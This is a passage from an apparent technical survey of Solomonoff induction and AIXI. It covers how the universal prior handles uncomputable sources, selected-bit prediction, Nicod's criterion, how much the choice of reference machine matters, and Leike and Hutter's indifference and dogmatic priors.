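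No computable predictor can match this on every list. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the harder part of the lemma, which is that for some lists, any description that a machine must decode within a computable time limit needs a number of bits proportional to n. A computable predictor with a small loss would provide a shorter description, because one can encode data in about as many bits as a predictor loses on them. Every computable predictor therefore loses at least some fixed fraction of a bit per answer on average on those lists. M avoids this loss only because its forecasts are uncomputable.

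Even so, M never converges on a correct hypothesis about the box. Every program that has matched the answers so far will eventually print a wrong one or stop printing, since otherwise it would solve the halting problem. Some probabilistic hypotheses, including M itself, keep their weight, but none gives the infinite sequence of answers a positive probability. M's total loss therefore grows without limit, however slowly.

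Now suppose the box displays the binary digits of Omega, which Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a universal machine with self-delimiting programs halts when it reads coin flips. Omega has a short definition, but its digits are incompressible. According to *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, describing the first n digits takes at least n − log₂ n − 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, up to a constant, even for someone who already knows n. For a million digits, this bound is about 29 bits less than a million, up to the constant. M's loss therefore stays at about one bit per digit, however many digits it sees.

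Omega and the halting answers contain the same information at very different densities. The first 20 digits of Omega are enough to work out which of the roughly one million candidate programs of up to 20 bits halt. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states that a suitable halting sequence contains enough information to compute Omega, but that its first n places contain at most about log₂ n bits of that information.

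When M predicts the digits of Omega, the hypothesis that they come from a fair coin always keeps at least a fixed share of M's weight. This hypothesis is false, because Omega's definition fixes every digit. But no computable predictor can beat the fair coin by more than a constant number of bits, so a person who correctly guessed where the digits came from would be no better at predicting the next million digits.

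The third process is a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. The true source again has zero weight, but M gives positive weight to sources that closely approximate it. Hutter compares M with the mixture behind Laplace's rule, which weights all possible biases equally. That mixture is computable even though most of the biases in it are not, so M dominates it. The mixture's expected regret against a forecaster who knows the bias grows like ½ log₂ n, and M's can exceed this by only a constant. After a million tosses of a roughly balanced coin, M's expected regret is about 10 bits, plus constants. If the bias were computable, the regret would stop growing.

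| Process | M's result on the first million bits | What M can believe |
|---|---|---|
| Halting box | Total loss of at most about 50 bits, plus a constant | No hypothesis that gives every answer correctly |
| Digits of Omega | Total loss of about a million bits | That the digits are fair coin flips |
| Coin with an uncomputable bias | About 10 bits of expected regret, plus constants | That the bias is close to its true value |

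M's false belief about the coin is harmless. A million tosses leave a statistical uncertainty of about 0.0005 in the bias, and some computable numbers are much closer than that to the true value. M's errors about the box and Omega differ because no hypothesis in the class is even approximately the right account of either process.

### What a halting oracle adds

One could repair this by enlarging the class. Suppose the reference machine and the hypotheses can consult a halting oracle. A short program can then give every answer the box displays by passing each question to the oracle. The new version of M gives this program positive weight, so M's total loss on the box never exceeds a fixed number of bits. The same is true of Omega, because a program can compute its digits with the oracle. The class now also includes a coin whose bias is Omega, although it still excludes almost all biases.

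But the oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs. A second box could display whether each program that consults the oracle halts, and Turing's argument again shows that no such program can compute all of those answers. Barzdin's counting trick still works one level up, so the new learner would predict the second box with a loss of about 2 log₂ n bits and never settle on a hypothesis about it. A learner with a stronger oracle would have the same problem at the next level.

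The original M could do very badly on the second box. If the nth program on the list uses the oracle to compute the nth digit of Omega and halts only if that digit is 1, the box displays Omega and M loses one bit per answer. M's success with the first box depended on the answers being only one level beyond what programs can compute.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that no choice of class can avoid this kind of limit. Its example is a learner whose hypotheses are all the descriptions in some powerful formal logic. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot define truth for its own statements. A device that could correctly label every statement in the logic true or false would therefore have no description in that logic. If an alien claimed to own such a device, the learner would give the claim zero probability, while most people would give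 it a small positive probability.

The post's second argument adapts Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words" seems to define that number in eleven words. For any prior P, let x be the first object to which P gives less than some absurdly small probability. That sentence describes x briefly, so a prior that really favoured simple descriptions should give x a higher probability. One reader objected that the sentence doesn't count as a description, because nobody can use it to compute x. The reply was that physics might turn out to allow a device that finds x and shows it to us.

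The objection is a good defence of M as a predictor. A description that nobody can compute with gives no forecasts, so omitting it puts M at no disadvantage against other algorithms. As an account of reasonable belief, though, M is more dogmatic than its defenders usually want to be. A person can understand the claim that a box solves the halting problem and think it unlikely without ruling it out, but M gives it zero weight, which can never change.

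### When only part of the data follows a rule

M can still learn to use a box it has no correct hypothesis about. Suppose a second box repeats each display of the first. One hypothesis in M's class treats the first box as a fair coin and the second as its copy. M's regret against this hypothesis stays bounded, even if the displays are Omega's digits. But bounded regret on the whole sequence doesn't guarantee that M will learn the copying rule for every sequence the first box could display.

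Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied a simple form of that question, in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it and the odd bits can be anything. Machine learning problems often have this structure. For example, a handwriting recognition program receives an image and then its label, and the label may follow from the image by a fairly simple rule even if nobody can model which images will come next. If the odd bits have a computable source, so does the whole sequence, and M converges in the usual way. Lattimore and colleagues proved that for some other choices of the odd bits, M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

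The failure comes from programs that stop printing. For any number n, a program can build a string z while computing rising lower bounds on M. Whenever these bounds show that z followed by some bit has a probability above 2^(−n), the program appends the opposite bit. Each step rules out a continuation with more than 2^(−n) of the probability, so the program takes at most 2^n steps and then runs forever without printing more. Under M, each continuation of the final z therefore has a probability of at most 2^(−n).

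But M(z) is much larger, because the program that built z takes only the number n as input and so contributes about 2^(−K(n)). For n = 100, K(n) is at most about 13 bits plus a constant. Given z, M's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 therefore sum to at most about 2^(−86) times a constant. Almost all the remaining weight is on programs that print z and then nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues joined such strings end to end, with values of n that grow fast enough, and then doubled every bit. On the resulting sequence, M's probability for the repeated bit falls short of 1 by more than a fixed margin infinitely often.

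However, none of the missing probability has to be on the wrong bit. Normalized M, which is M after Solomonoff's rescaling, does converge to 1 on the even bits of this sequence and every other sequence with the copying rule. M and normalized M give the two bits the same relative odds, so someone who always guesses the likelier bit will eventually get every copy right with either version. Normalization rarely matters for forecasts, but here it determines whether the probabilities converge.

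The positive theorem covers any computable rule that sometimes predicts the next bit and sometimes abstains, provided that it is always right when it predicts. Running the rule alongside a program that breaks it shows exactly where the first error occurs, so the program amounts to a self-delimiting description of a finite string that ends with the error. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved that along any infinite sequence, such descriptions account for a vanishing share of M's weight, so the programs that follow the rule come to outweigh those that break it.

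The rule can even require running other programs. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a sequence that lists programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. If every listed program outputs something, normalized M learns to predict these bits. The halting box is harder because a rule that runs each listed program and predicts a 1 if it halts would run forever on the others instead of abstaining. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules that may run forever.

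They also left open what happens when the rule gives probabilities instead of definite bits, such as a 90% chance that each label is correct. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that normalized M always learns such rules. Kusum proved that a different predictor always learns them, one that uses a reflective oracle and dominates every hypothesis that programs with the same oracle can express.

Kusum's theorem concerns incomplete models, which describe some features of a process and leave the rest open. After each history, the model gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. For the copying rule, both limits equal the previous bit at even positions, and at odd positions they are 0 and 1, which excludes nothing. The limits must be computable, but the process that generates the data need not be. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to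 the permitted range. If the true process respects the limits, then

2 · E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) · ln 2,

where E is the expectation under the true process, K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the two limits, and C is a constant. The sum is finite on average, so the forecasts approach the permitted range with probability one. If K(l, u) + C is 100 bits, for example, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over all time.

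The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself, which makes the same forecasts except that it moves any forecast outside the limits to the nearest limit. If the true process stays within the limits, these corrections can only help on average. But the copy is one of the hypotheses that the predictor dominates, so the copy's total advantage over the predictor is bounded, and the predictor can't keep making forecasts that need large corrections. M lacks a similar guarantee because its forecasts are only limit-computable, and a hypothesis that uses them needn't belong to M's class.

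The same method gives a result about calibration, the match between probabilities and frequencies. For example, the occasions on which the reflective predictor's forecast is between 0.6 and 0.7 can be grouped together, with less weight on forecasts near the ends of the range. If their total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of ones among them converges to that range. This holds for every infinite sequence, including those that no hypothesis in the class describes correctly. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary M, so the question Lattimore and colleagues left open about probabilistic rules remains open.

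### How a universal law gets a positive prior

"All ravens are black" covers every raven that will ever appear, and some well-known priors give it zero probability from the start. After 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the next one is black. But the probability that the next k are all black is 1001/(1001 + k), which approaches zero as k grows. Even for a population of a million ravens, Hutter calculates a probability of only about 0.1% that all of them are black. Carnap's methods, which generalize Laplace's rule by adding other fixed positive numbers to the counts, also give the law zero probability in an infinite population.

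The law that all ravens are black gets probability zero because the prior spreads belief smoothly over all possible proportions of black ravens, which leaves nothing for the single value of 100%. One response is to replace exact laws with claims such as "at least 99% of ravens are black", which has a probability above 99.99% after 1,000 black ravens. Hutter finds this unattractive and would give the exact law its own share of the prior. If the law gets half the prior and the other half is spread evenly, the probability of the law after n black ravens is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 99.9% after 1,000. The probability that the next raven isn't black is then 1/(n + 2)², compared with 1/(n + 2) when the whole prior is spread evenly.

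M gives this law substantial weight from the start, without any special adjustment, because "print black ravens forever" is a short program. The same applies to other special values, such as 1/2 for a fair coin or 1/6 for a fair die, because every computable proportion ν gets weight 2^(−K(ν)). *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines belief in the law as the total weight of all programs that never print a non-black raven. If the data come from a computable source that never produces a non-black raven, this belief converges to 1 with probability one.

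As with any run of ones, short programs that break the pattern late make this convergence slower than any computable rate. They also make M's probability of an exception rise and fall as the run continues. Hutter shows that after n black ravens, the probability that the next will be an exception is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n is a simple number such as 2^20 than when it is a typical number of the same size. He admits that this looks odd, but points out that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason. If the sequence's starting point is uncertain, averaging over the possible starting points smooths out these peaks.

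M therefore avoids Carnap's problem for computable laws but not for uncomputable ones. "The halting box is always right" is also an exact law, and M gives it probability zero for all n, just as Laplace's rule does with the law about ravens. In both cases the learner can be nearly certain about the next observation and still give the law no chance of being true.

### When a black raven counts against the law

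In the early twentieth century, the philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that seeing an F that is also a G supports the claim that all Fs are Gs. It seems obvious, for example, that seeing a black raven supports "all ravens are black". Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that, strangely, a green apple should support this claim too. The claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which a green apple supports by Nicod's criterion.

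Leike and Hutter proved that M doesn't satisfy the criterion. Their four symbols stand for black ravens, non-black ravens, black non-ravens and non-black non-ravens. In their simplest example, the reference machine gives about half of its weight to a world with only non-black non-ravens, a quarter to one with only black ravens, and slightly less than a quarter to one with a single black raven followed by endless non-black ravens. The prior belief in the law that all ravens are black is at least 75%. If the first observation is a black raven, it rules out the world without ravens, which had counted toward the law. If 1% of the weight is left for everything else, belief in the law falls to at most 53%.

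This example depends on an unusual machine, but their main theorem does not. On every computable sequence that obeys the law, even one in which every raven is black, M's belief in the law falls infinitely often. Each observation eliminates the programs that didn't predict it. Belief falls when an observation eliminates a larger fraction of the weight that supports the law than of the weight that contradicts it.

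Programs that stop printing cause this. A program that prints black ravens and then stops has never printed a counterexample, so its weight counts in favour of the law until the next raven eliminates it. Leike and Hutter construct such a program that contains only a simple number n. It prints black ravens until the first later time t with no short description, where it gets stuck. This program needs only about K(n) bits, whereas one that prints a different symbol at time t must contain a description of t, which can be far longer. The next black raven therefore eliminates much more weight for the law than against it.

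Normalization removes this effect by redistributing the weight of the programs that stop. On any computable sequence that obeys the law, from some point on, every observation raises normalized M's belief in the law. But the criterion still fails in other ways. If a computable sequence obeys the law and contains infinitely many things other than black ravens, then at some point seeing a black raven instead would have lowered normalized M's belief in the law. Leike and Hutter insert black ravens at such points to construct an uncomputable sequence on which belief in the law falls infinitely often. Their method doesn't settle what happens with random data, where the result may depend on the reference machine and the particular observations.

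They conclude that Nicod's criterion is wrong. Leike supports this with a 1967 example from the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so drawing one is evidence for the world where the law is false.

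Good's example justifies some of M's violations better than others. In his example, and when a black raven appears unexpectedly among other things, the observation favours a world with exceptions. On an unbroken run of black ravens, M's belief in the law falls because the sequence didn't end. That makes sense if M's lost probability is the chance that the sequence ends, since each new raven then rules out a world that ended with the law intact. If the lost probability only represents ignorance about what comes next, a program that stopped was never evidence for the law, and the belief falls because of how Leike and Hutter count that program's weight.

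## How the choice of reference machine affects prediction

M gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter its program is, and the program's length depends on the reference machine. There are infinitely many universal machines, and so infinitely many versions of M. They all dominate the same hypotheses and converge to the truth on the same computable sources, but they can make very different forecasts from the same data. Defenders usually reply that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant. This is a theorem, but it is less reassuring the larger the constant is.

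### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U is universal, some header makes it imitate V. Programmers would call this header a compiler or an interpreter for V's language. If the shortest such header has c bits, then for every object s,

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c.

To prove this, we put the header in front of the shortest program that makes V produce s. U reads the header, treats the rest of the input as V would, and produces s. The combined program has K_V(s) + c bits, so U's shortest program for s can't be longer than that. Swapping the machines gives K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + c′, where c′ is the length of the shortest header that makes V imitate U. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger of c and c′, for any s.

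The same header proves a version for priors. Coin flips start with it with probability 2^(−c), and the later flips then serve as random input to V, so

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x).

On any data, the total log loss of a learner that uses U exceeds that of a learner that uses V by at most c bits. *Law without law* (2017) follows the usual practice of treating inequalities like these as permission to pick any universal machine and define everything relative to it.

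### What the constant hides

Suppose each machine can imitate the other using a 100-bit program. Choosing one machine over the other then adds at most 100 bits to a learner's total log loss, or an average of at most 0.0001 bits per observation over a million observations. But the bound doesn't determine when the extra loss occurs. It can all occur on a single forecast, if the learner gives the actual outcome a probability of 2^(−100) when the other machine would give it a probability near 1, or over the first few hundred forecasts, when the learner has the most to learn.

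The effect on beliefs can be even larger. One hypothesis may be 100 bits shorter than another on U and 100 bits longer on V, so the odds between them differ by a factor of 2^200 from one machine to the other. In the table, hypothesis A predicts every observed bit with certainty and hypothesis B gives each a probability of 1/2, so each bit doubles the odds of A against B.

| | Machine U | Machine V |
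|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for A | 200 bits | 300 bits |
| Shortest program for B | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| Odds on A at the start | 2^100 to 1 | 1 to 2^100 |
| Odds on A after 100 observations | 2^200 to 1 | Even |
| Odds on A after 200 observations | 2^300 to 1 | 2^100 to 1 |

The learner with machine V needs 200 observations to reach the odds that the other learner started with. It would need far more if the hypotheses were harder to tell apart. If one gave each bit a 51% chance of being 1 and the other 50%, each observation would provide about 0.0003 bits of evidence on average, so the learner would need about 690,000 observations to gather 200 bits. If the two hypotheses made the same predictions until some future date, no evidence before that date could change the odds.

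The order in which one chooses the machines and the data also matters. Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes two machines and then looks at longer and longer strings, the complexities per bit converge, because the constant is divided by a growing length. But if one fixes the string and then chooses the machines, the complexities can differ by any amount. The theorem still guarantees that if one of our two machines puts the complexities of two objects more than 200 bits apart, the same object is simpler on both machines. If the gap is smaller, the order may differ.

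### A machine for any prediction

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. A million coin tosses produce a string s. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so random input produces it with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine. This second machine is universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 added to the front, but it gives s a probability of more than one half. The invariance theorem still holds, because the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second one.

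A similar construction can produce any forecast. Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 zeros, and we want it to expect 1,000 ones next. We can build a machine that imitates the ordinary machine if its first ten input bits are all 1, and otherwise prints 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones before copying the rest of its input. The prior from this machine gives the whole 2,000-bit string a probability of at least 1023/1024, so after the zeros, the learner expects the ones with at least that probability. If a 0 comes next instead, it rules out the programs that print the ones, and the learner's forecasts from then on are the same as with the ordinary machine.

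The same trick works for any finite data, any finite continuation and any probability below one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Leike and Hutter's more general result that universal priors can be distributed arbitrarily over the strings of any given length.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, by Sven Neth, connects the choice of machine to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and somebody has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first hypothesis predicts that the next one will be green and the second that it will be blue. Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the machine. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, the hypotheses correspond to a program that prints zeros forever and one that prints, say, ten zeros and then ones. The first program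 is shorter in Python, but the second is shorter on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, whose basic operations are different. Without a reason to reject such machines, Solomonoff induction gives no reason to expect a green emerald. Neth adds that predictions depend on how one encodes a real problem, such as the state of the stock market, as a string of bits.

### Whether short programs mean a simple world

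Although Solomonoff presented his prior as a form of Occam's razor, it doesn't assume in the long run that the world is simple, since M converges to a source with a billion-bit program as surely as to one with a ten-bit program. Some preference among hypotheses is also unavoidable. Infinitely many hypotheses can't share a total weight of one equally, so for any positive threshold, such as a millionth, any prior must give all but finitely many of them less weight than that.

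With limited data, the weights encode a substantive expectation that the data will have a short program on the reference machine. This expectation may have little to do with simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can describe any probability distribution as a preference for simplicity by designing a code that gives the most probable strings the shortest codewords. For example, a string with probability 1/1024 gets a ten-bit codeword.

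Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, shows that one can even define M without favouring short programs. Suppose that, instead of fair coin flips, we feed the machine flips of a coin that lands on 0 nine times out of ten. A program of twenty 0s now has a probability of about 12%, while a program of ten 1s has a probability of one in ten billion, so the longer program gets far more weight. One might expect this to produce a different family of priors, but it doesn't. Sterkenburg's representation theorem is as follows:

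*Take any computable source of input bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The priors that universal machines produce from this source are exactly the priors that universal machines produce from fair coin flips.*

The only restriction is that each of the machine's headers must have a positive probability under the source. The proof groups programs by their headers. The probability of a header under the biased coin becomes the weight of the hypothesis that follows it. Sterkenburg shows that every hypothesis in M's class follows some header, so the result is a mixture that gives each of them a positive weight. To get the same mixture from a fair coin, one builds another machine that assigns each hypothesis input strings whose probabilities add up to its weight. A hypothesis with weight 5/8, for instance, could get the inputs that begin with 0 (probability 1/2)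 and those that begin with 100 (probability 1/8).

Sterkenburg uses a related argument against Hutter's claim that the weights 2^(−K) are optimal. The mixture with those weights is itself one of the hypotheses in the class, so every version of M gives it some weight, such as 1/1000. If we break this mixture into its components, each hypothesis ν gets an extra weight of 2^(−K(ν))/1000. We can therefore write every version of M with weights that are at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K), so optimality up to a constant factor doesn't single out any of them. Whether this matters in practice again depends on the constant.

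He concludes that the connection with Occam's razor comes from one particular way of writing the definition. Solomonoff's other motivation, that input strings of equal length deserve equal probability, has the same problem. Dominance, which makes these priors reliable, holds however one writes them.

Each particular prior keeps its preference despite the theorem. For a given machine, M assigns the same probabilities under either description, and strings with short programs on that machine still get high probabilities. But the theorem undermines the idea that this is a preference for simplicity in a machine-independent sense. A learner that uses M is committed to expecting strings that have short programs on its machine, and describing this as a bet on a simple world adds nothing until somebody justifies the choice of machine.

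### Neth's dilemma

One reply to worries about the choice of machine is that the disagreements disappear with enough data. Any two versions of M dominate each other, so neither gives probability zero to anything the other gives positive probability. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, they then merge. With probability one under either prior, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, including events about the whole infinite future, shrinks to zero. (This treats the priors as ordinary probability measures, setting aside lost probability. If the data have a computable source, both learners converge to its probabilities anyway.) But Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of M, there are some sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. The theorem also doesn't settle what to expect after a particular finite number of emeralds.

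Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually respond to M's uncomputability by proposing to approximate it, for example by searching for short programs only for a fixed time. Neth argues that they can't combine this reply with the reply that predictions based on different reference machines converge. Any usable approximation is a computable probability measure, and by Putnam's argument it must give probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, and then the merging theorem doesn't guarantee that their predictions converge.

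In Neth's simplest example, one learner treats every bit as a fair coin flip and another is certain that all the bits are zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it 1. More generally, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one learner considers something possible and the other gives it probability zero, the first must give some probability to the two of them polarizing, meaning that the same evidence drives them towards the greatest possible disagreement.

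The approximations might differ because they start from different machines or because they approximate the same machine in different ways, so finding the right machine would not be enough to make them agree. One could require all acceptable approximations to give positive probability to the same events, but then they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid.

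A referee suggested that a learner could have M as its real prior and use approximations only to calculate and report its probabilities. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make M its real prior. Neth's reply seems right for any agent whose behaviour depends entirely on the approximation.

A limited form of the convergence reply still holds, because two approximations that both give positive weight to the true source will converge to it, whatever machines they started from. A defender could argue that sensible approximations will eventually agree about any source that is simple and fast enough for all of them to include. But it is a substantive assumption that the world contains only such sources. Neth points out that needing such an assumption is not a problem for subjective Bayesians, who never claimed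 that a prior could be free of assumptions about the world.

### The search for a natural machine

Convergence would matter less if there were a good reason to prefer one machine. Müller looked for such a reason in how machines simulate each other. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to simulate. For example, the machine that favours the million coin tosses needs one extra bit to simulate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate it.

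Müller defines a random walk over universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine and feeds it a random bit. After reading the bit, the machine behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that one. (If only one value of the bit leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that value.) Machines that are easy to imitate should come up often. If the fraction of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, these fractions could be used to weight an average of all the machines' priors, giving a single prior that didn't depend on any one machine.

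Müller proved that a random walk between universal machines, in which random input bits determine which machine the current one emulates next, doesn't settle into a stable distribution. His proof uses a series of universal machines T₁, T₂, T₃, …. Tᵢ reads i bits and becomes an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0. Otherwise it becomes the next machine in the series. The chance of moving on is 1/2 from T₁, 3/4 from T₂ and 7/8 from T₃, and the product of all these chances is about 0.29. Each time the walk reaches T₁, it therefore has about a 29% chance of following the series forever and never returning. In the long run, the probability of being at any given machine goes to zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus that keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself.

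Some smaller collections of machines do have stable fractions. In one example, a certain string of input bits resets every machine in the collection to the same universal machine. But somebody has to choose the string and the machine, and the fractions depend on both.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Any computable rule that renames outputs one for one, such as swapping s with a string of a million zeros, can be applied to every machine. If one machine could imitate another with a 100-bit header before the renaming, it still can, because both now print the new names. So we can't tell whether s or the string of zeros is the simple one from which machines can imitate which and how long a header they need. Müller argues that any other attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine will face the same ambiguity.

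Renaming is also a problem for the more modest proposal of accepting only machines that have short compilers for one another. This proposal excludes the machine that favours s, since ordinary machines need a million bits to imitate it. But applying the renaming rule to all the ordinary machines produces a second family whose members have equally short compilers for one another, and the proposal gives no basis for choosing between the two families. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for a preferred machine will have this kind of problem, because such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

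### Measuring programs from what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues abandon absolute simplicity. They measure the length of a program relative to an *information vantage point*, which is all the information the learner already has. For example, one can specify the text of *Hamlet* by giving the whole play, but a compressed file is enough for someone with the right software, a one-line download command for someone with an internet connection, and the words "Text of Hamlet" for someone who knows the play by heart.

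Formally, the reference machine U gets an extra tape, q, that contains this information. The tape is called an oracle, but its contents can be as ordinary as a snapshot of the web. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that U prints a string beginning with x when it reads coin flips as input and can look things up in q. If q contains an interpreter for another programming language, a program can use that language by giving the interpreter's address. A million-bit interpreter may then add only a few dozen bits to the program's length.

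Their regret theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's entire code, including any data built into it. The information that p adds about the data x, for a learner who already has q, is

I(p : x | q) = log₂ M^(p,q)(x) − log₂ M^q(x).

This is the number of bits of loss that the learner would save by having p as well. The theorem is that on any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ I(p : x | q) − I(q : x | p) + C,

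where C depends only on U. The proof is short. A fixed header lets U run p from the extra tape, so M^p(x) is at least a constant fraction of the probability that the rival gives x. The regret is therefore at most log₂ M^p(x) − log₂ M^q(x) + C. Adding and subtracting log₂ M^(p,q)(x) splits this into the two information terms.

The first term is the useful information in the rival's code that the learner lacks. The second is the useful information in q that the rival lacks, and it lowers the bound. Unlike the older bound of K(ν) bits, this one doesn't increase with irrelevant code. For example, a predictor with a million random bits in its code has a complexity of about a million bits, but those bits don't raise the bound if they are unrelated to the data.

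Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of this information a short program can create. If a program of r bits generates the rival's code from q and random bits, the expected value of I(p : x | q) is at most r plus a constant.

This explains what is wrong with the machine that favours s. If s is a record of next year's coin tosses, no short program can find that machine from what anybody has now. If the tosses have already happened and the record is in q, the ordinary machine can find it with a short program too. This argument removes one half of Neth's dilemma, because a defender who uses it doesn't need the convergence reply. The other half remains, because M^q is uncomputable and different approximations to it can still disagree forever.

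### What the regret theorem leaves to choice

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that when q is finite, M^q is an ordinary universal prior for a machine with q built in. Their proposal therefore replaces a free choice of machine with a fact about what information the learner has. They still have to choose U, and they recommend one that is accessible from physics and has short interpreters for the machines in their proofs and the machines people share. They think the remaining choice matters little.

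How q organizes its information matters more. Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, for example, contains every possible 410-page book. Access to it is useless unless the librarians have put some books in special places, because otherwise the directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself. The lengths of the addresses in q play the same role as prior weights. Someone who grew up with a language in which "grue" is a basic word would have a q that makes the grue hypothesis short, and the theorem gives no reason to consider that person's starting point worse than ours.

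Past observations can also be either stored in q or treated as data. Suppose the past is a long run of zeros. If the zeros are data, the probability that the next bit is a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If they are in q and the learner starts afresh, that probability never falls below some fixed positive number, however long the run was. This is because the learner's regret on the new bits alone is bounded, even against a predictor that always predicts 1. Starting afresh gives a separate regret bound for each new task, but it multiplies the bound on total regret by the number of tasks.

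The proposal supports the optimality reading of M much better than the reliability reading, because the vantage point limits which rivals anyone could build but not what the world is like. If a computable source generates the data, M^q's expected loss exceeds that of any predictor by at most about the complexity of the source relative to q, and that complexity could be very large. Even the optimality reading needs a claim about nature. To conclude that no one could build a much better predictor, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that the physical Church–Turing thesis holds for the people who would design it, because a designer whose brain did something uncomputable might escape the bound.

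Finally, the theorem applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If the learner has to guess 0 or 1, as an agent has to commit to an action, a sequence like Putnam's can make every guess wrong. On that sequence, either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" is right at least half the time. Over a million bits, the learner therefore makes at least 500,000 more mistakes than a rival whose code contains almost no information about the data. Such a sequence is uncomputable and unlikely to arise naturally. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a bound for other kinds of loss may exist if it also counts information from a halting oracle, but they haven't proved one.

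## How the choice of reference machine affects an agent that acts

More data lets a predictor recover from a bad reference machine, but it may not help an agent, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI avoids any action that looks bad enough under its prior, so it never gets the observation that would correct the prior.

The invariance theorem limits how much a poor choice of reference machine can worsen a predictor's performance. Leike and Hutter constructed universal machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly, which shows that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

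### The indifference prior

Suppose AIXI has a finite lifetime of m steps, so that rewards after step m don't count, and that its actions are 0 and 1. We can use an ordinary reference machine to build a new one that splits each program into a scrambling string of m bits and an ordinary program. The new machine flips the agent's action at each step where the scrambling string has a 1, then runs the ordinary program on the scrambled actions.

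The scrambling string consists of coin flips, like every other part of a random program. If m is 2, the four possible strings turn the agent's actions into 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/4, whether it chooses 00 or 11. The percepts therefore have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. All policies have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't help, because even if the agent works out which of its past actions the machine flipped, a fresh coin flip scrambles the next one.

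This machine is easy to reject as unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. If the lifetime increases and the machine stays the same, the later actions reach the program unscrambled and the result no longer holds.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also works for agents with infinite lifetimes, and it is harder to dismiss. Its construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button", and AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ. It then uses an environment ν that gives every percept the same probability as ξ does for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent departs from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell", and a reward of 1 forever "heaven".

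Because π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's class. For a small positive number ε, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

This is still a universal prior, because ξ gives every environment in the class some weight and ξ′ keeps a fixed fraction of it.

If the agent has followed π so far, everything it has observed is equally probable with the punishment (ν) and without it (ξ), so updating leaves the ratio of ν's weight to ξ's at 1 to ε. The posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or 0.990 and 0.0099 if ε = 0.01, however long the agent follows π. The agent may still learn a great deal about its surroundings, since the environments inside ξ gain and lose weight as usual. Its forecasts are exactly those of the ordinary mixture.

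On a scale where 1 is full reward forever, departing from π is worth at most 0.0099 to the agent, because ν then contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most 1 before weighting. If the agent obeys π, ν and ξ agree, so obeying is worth the expected reward of π under the ordinary mixture. AIXI therefore obeys as long as that expectation stays above 0.01. If the left button gives 0.02 per step and the right button would give 1, an agent that initially expects moderate reward from the left button presses it forever and gets a fiftieth of the available reward.

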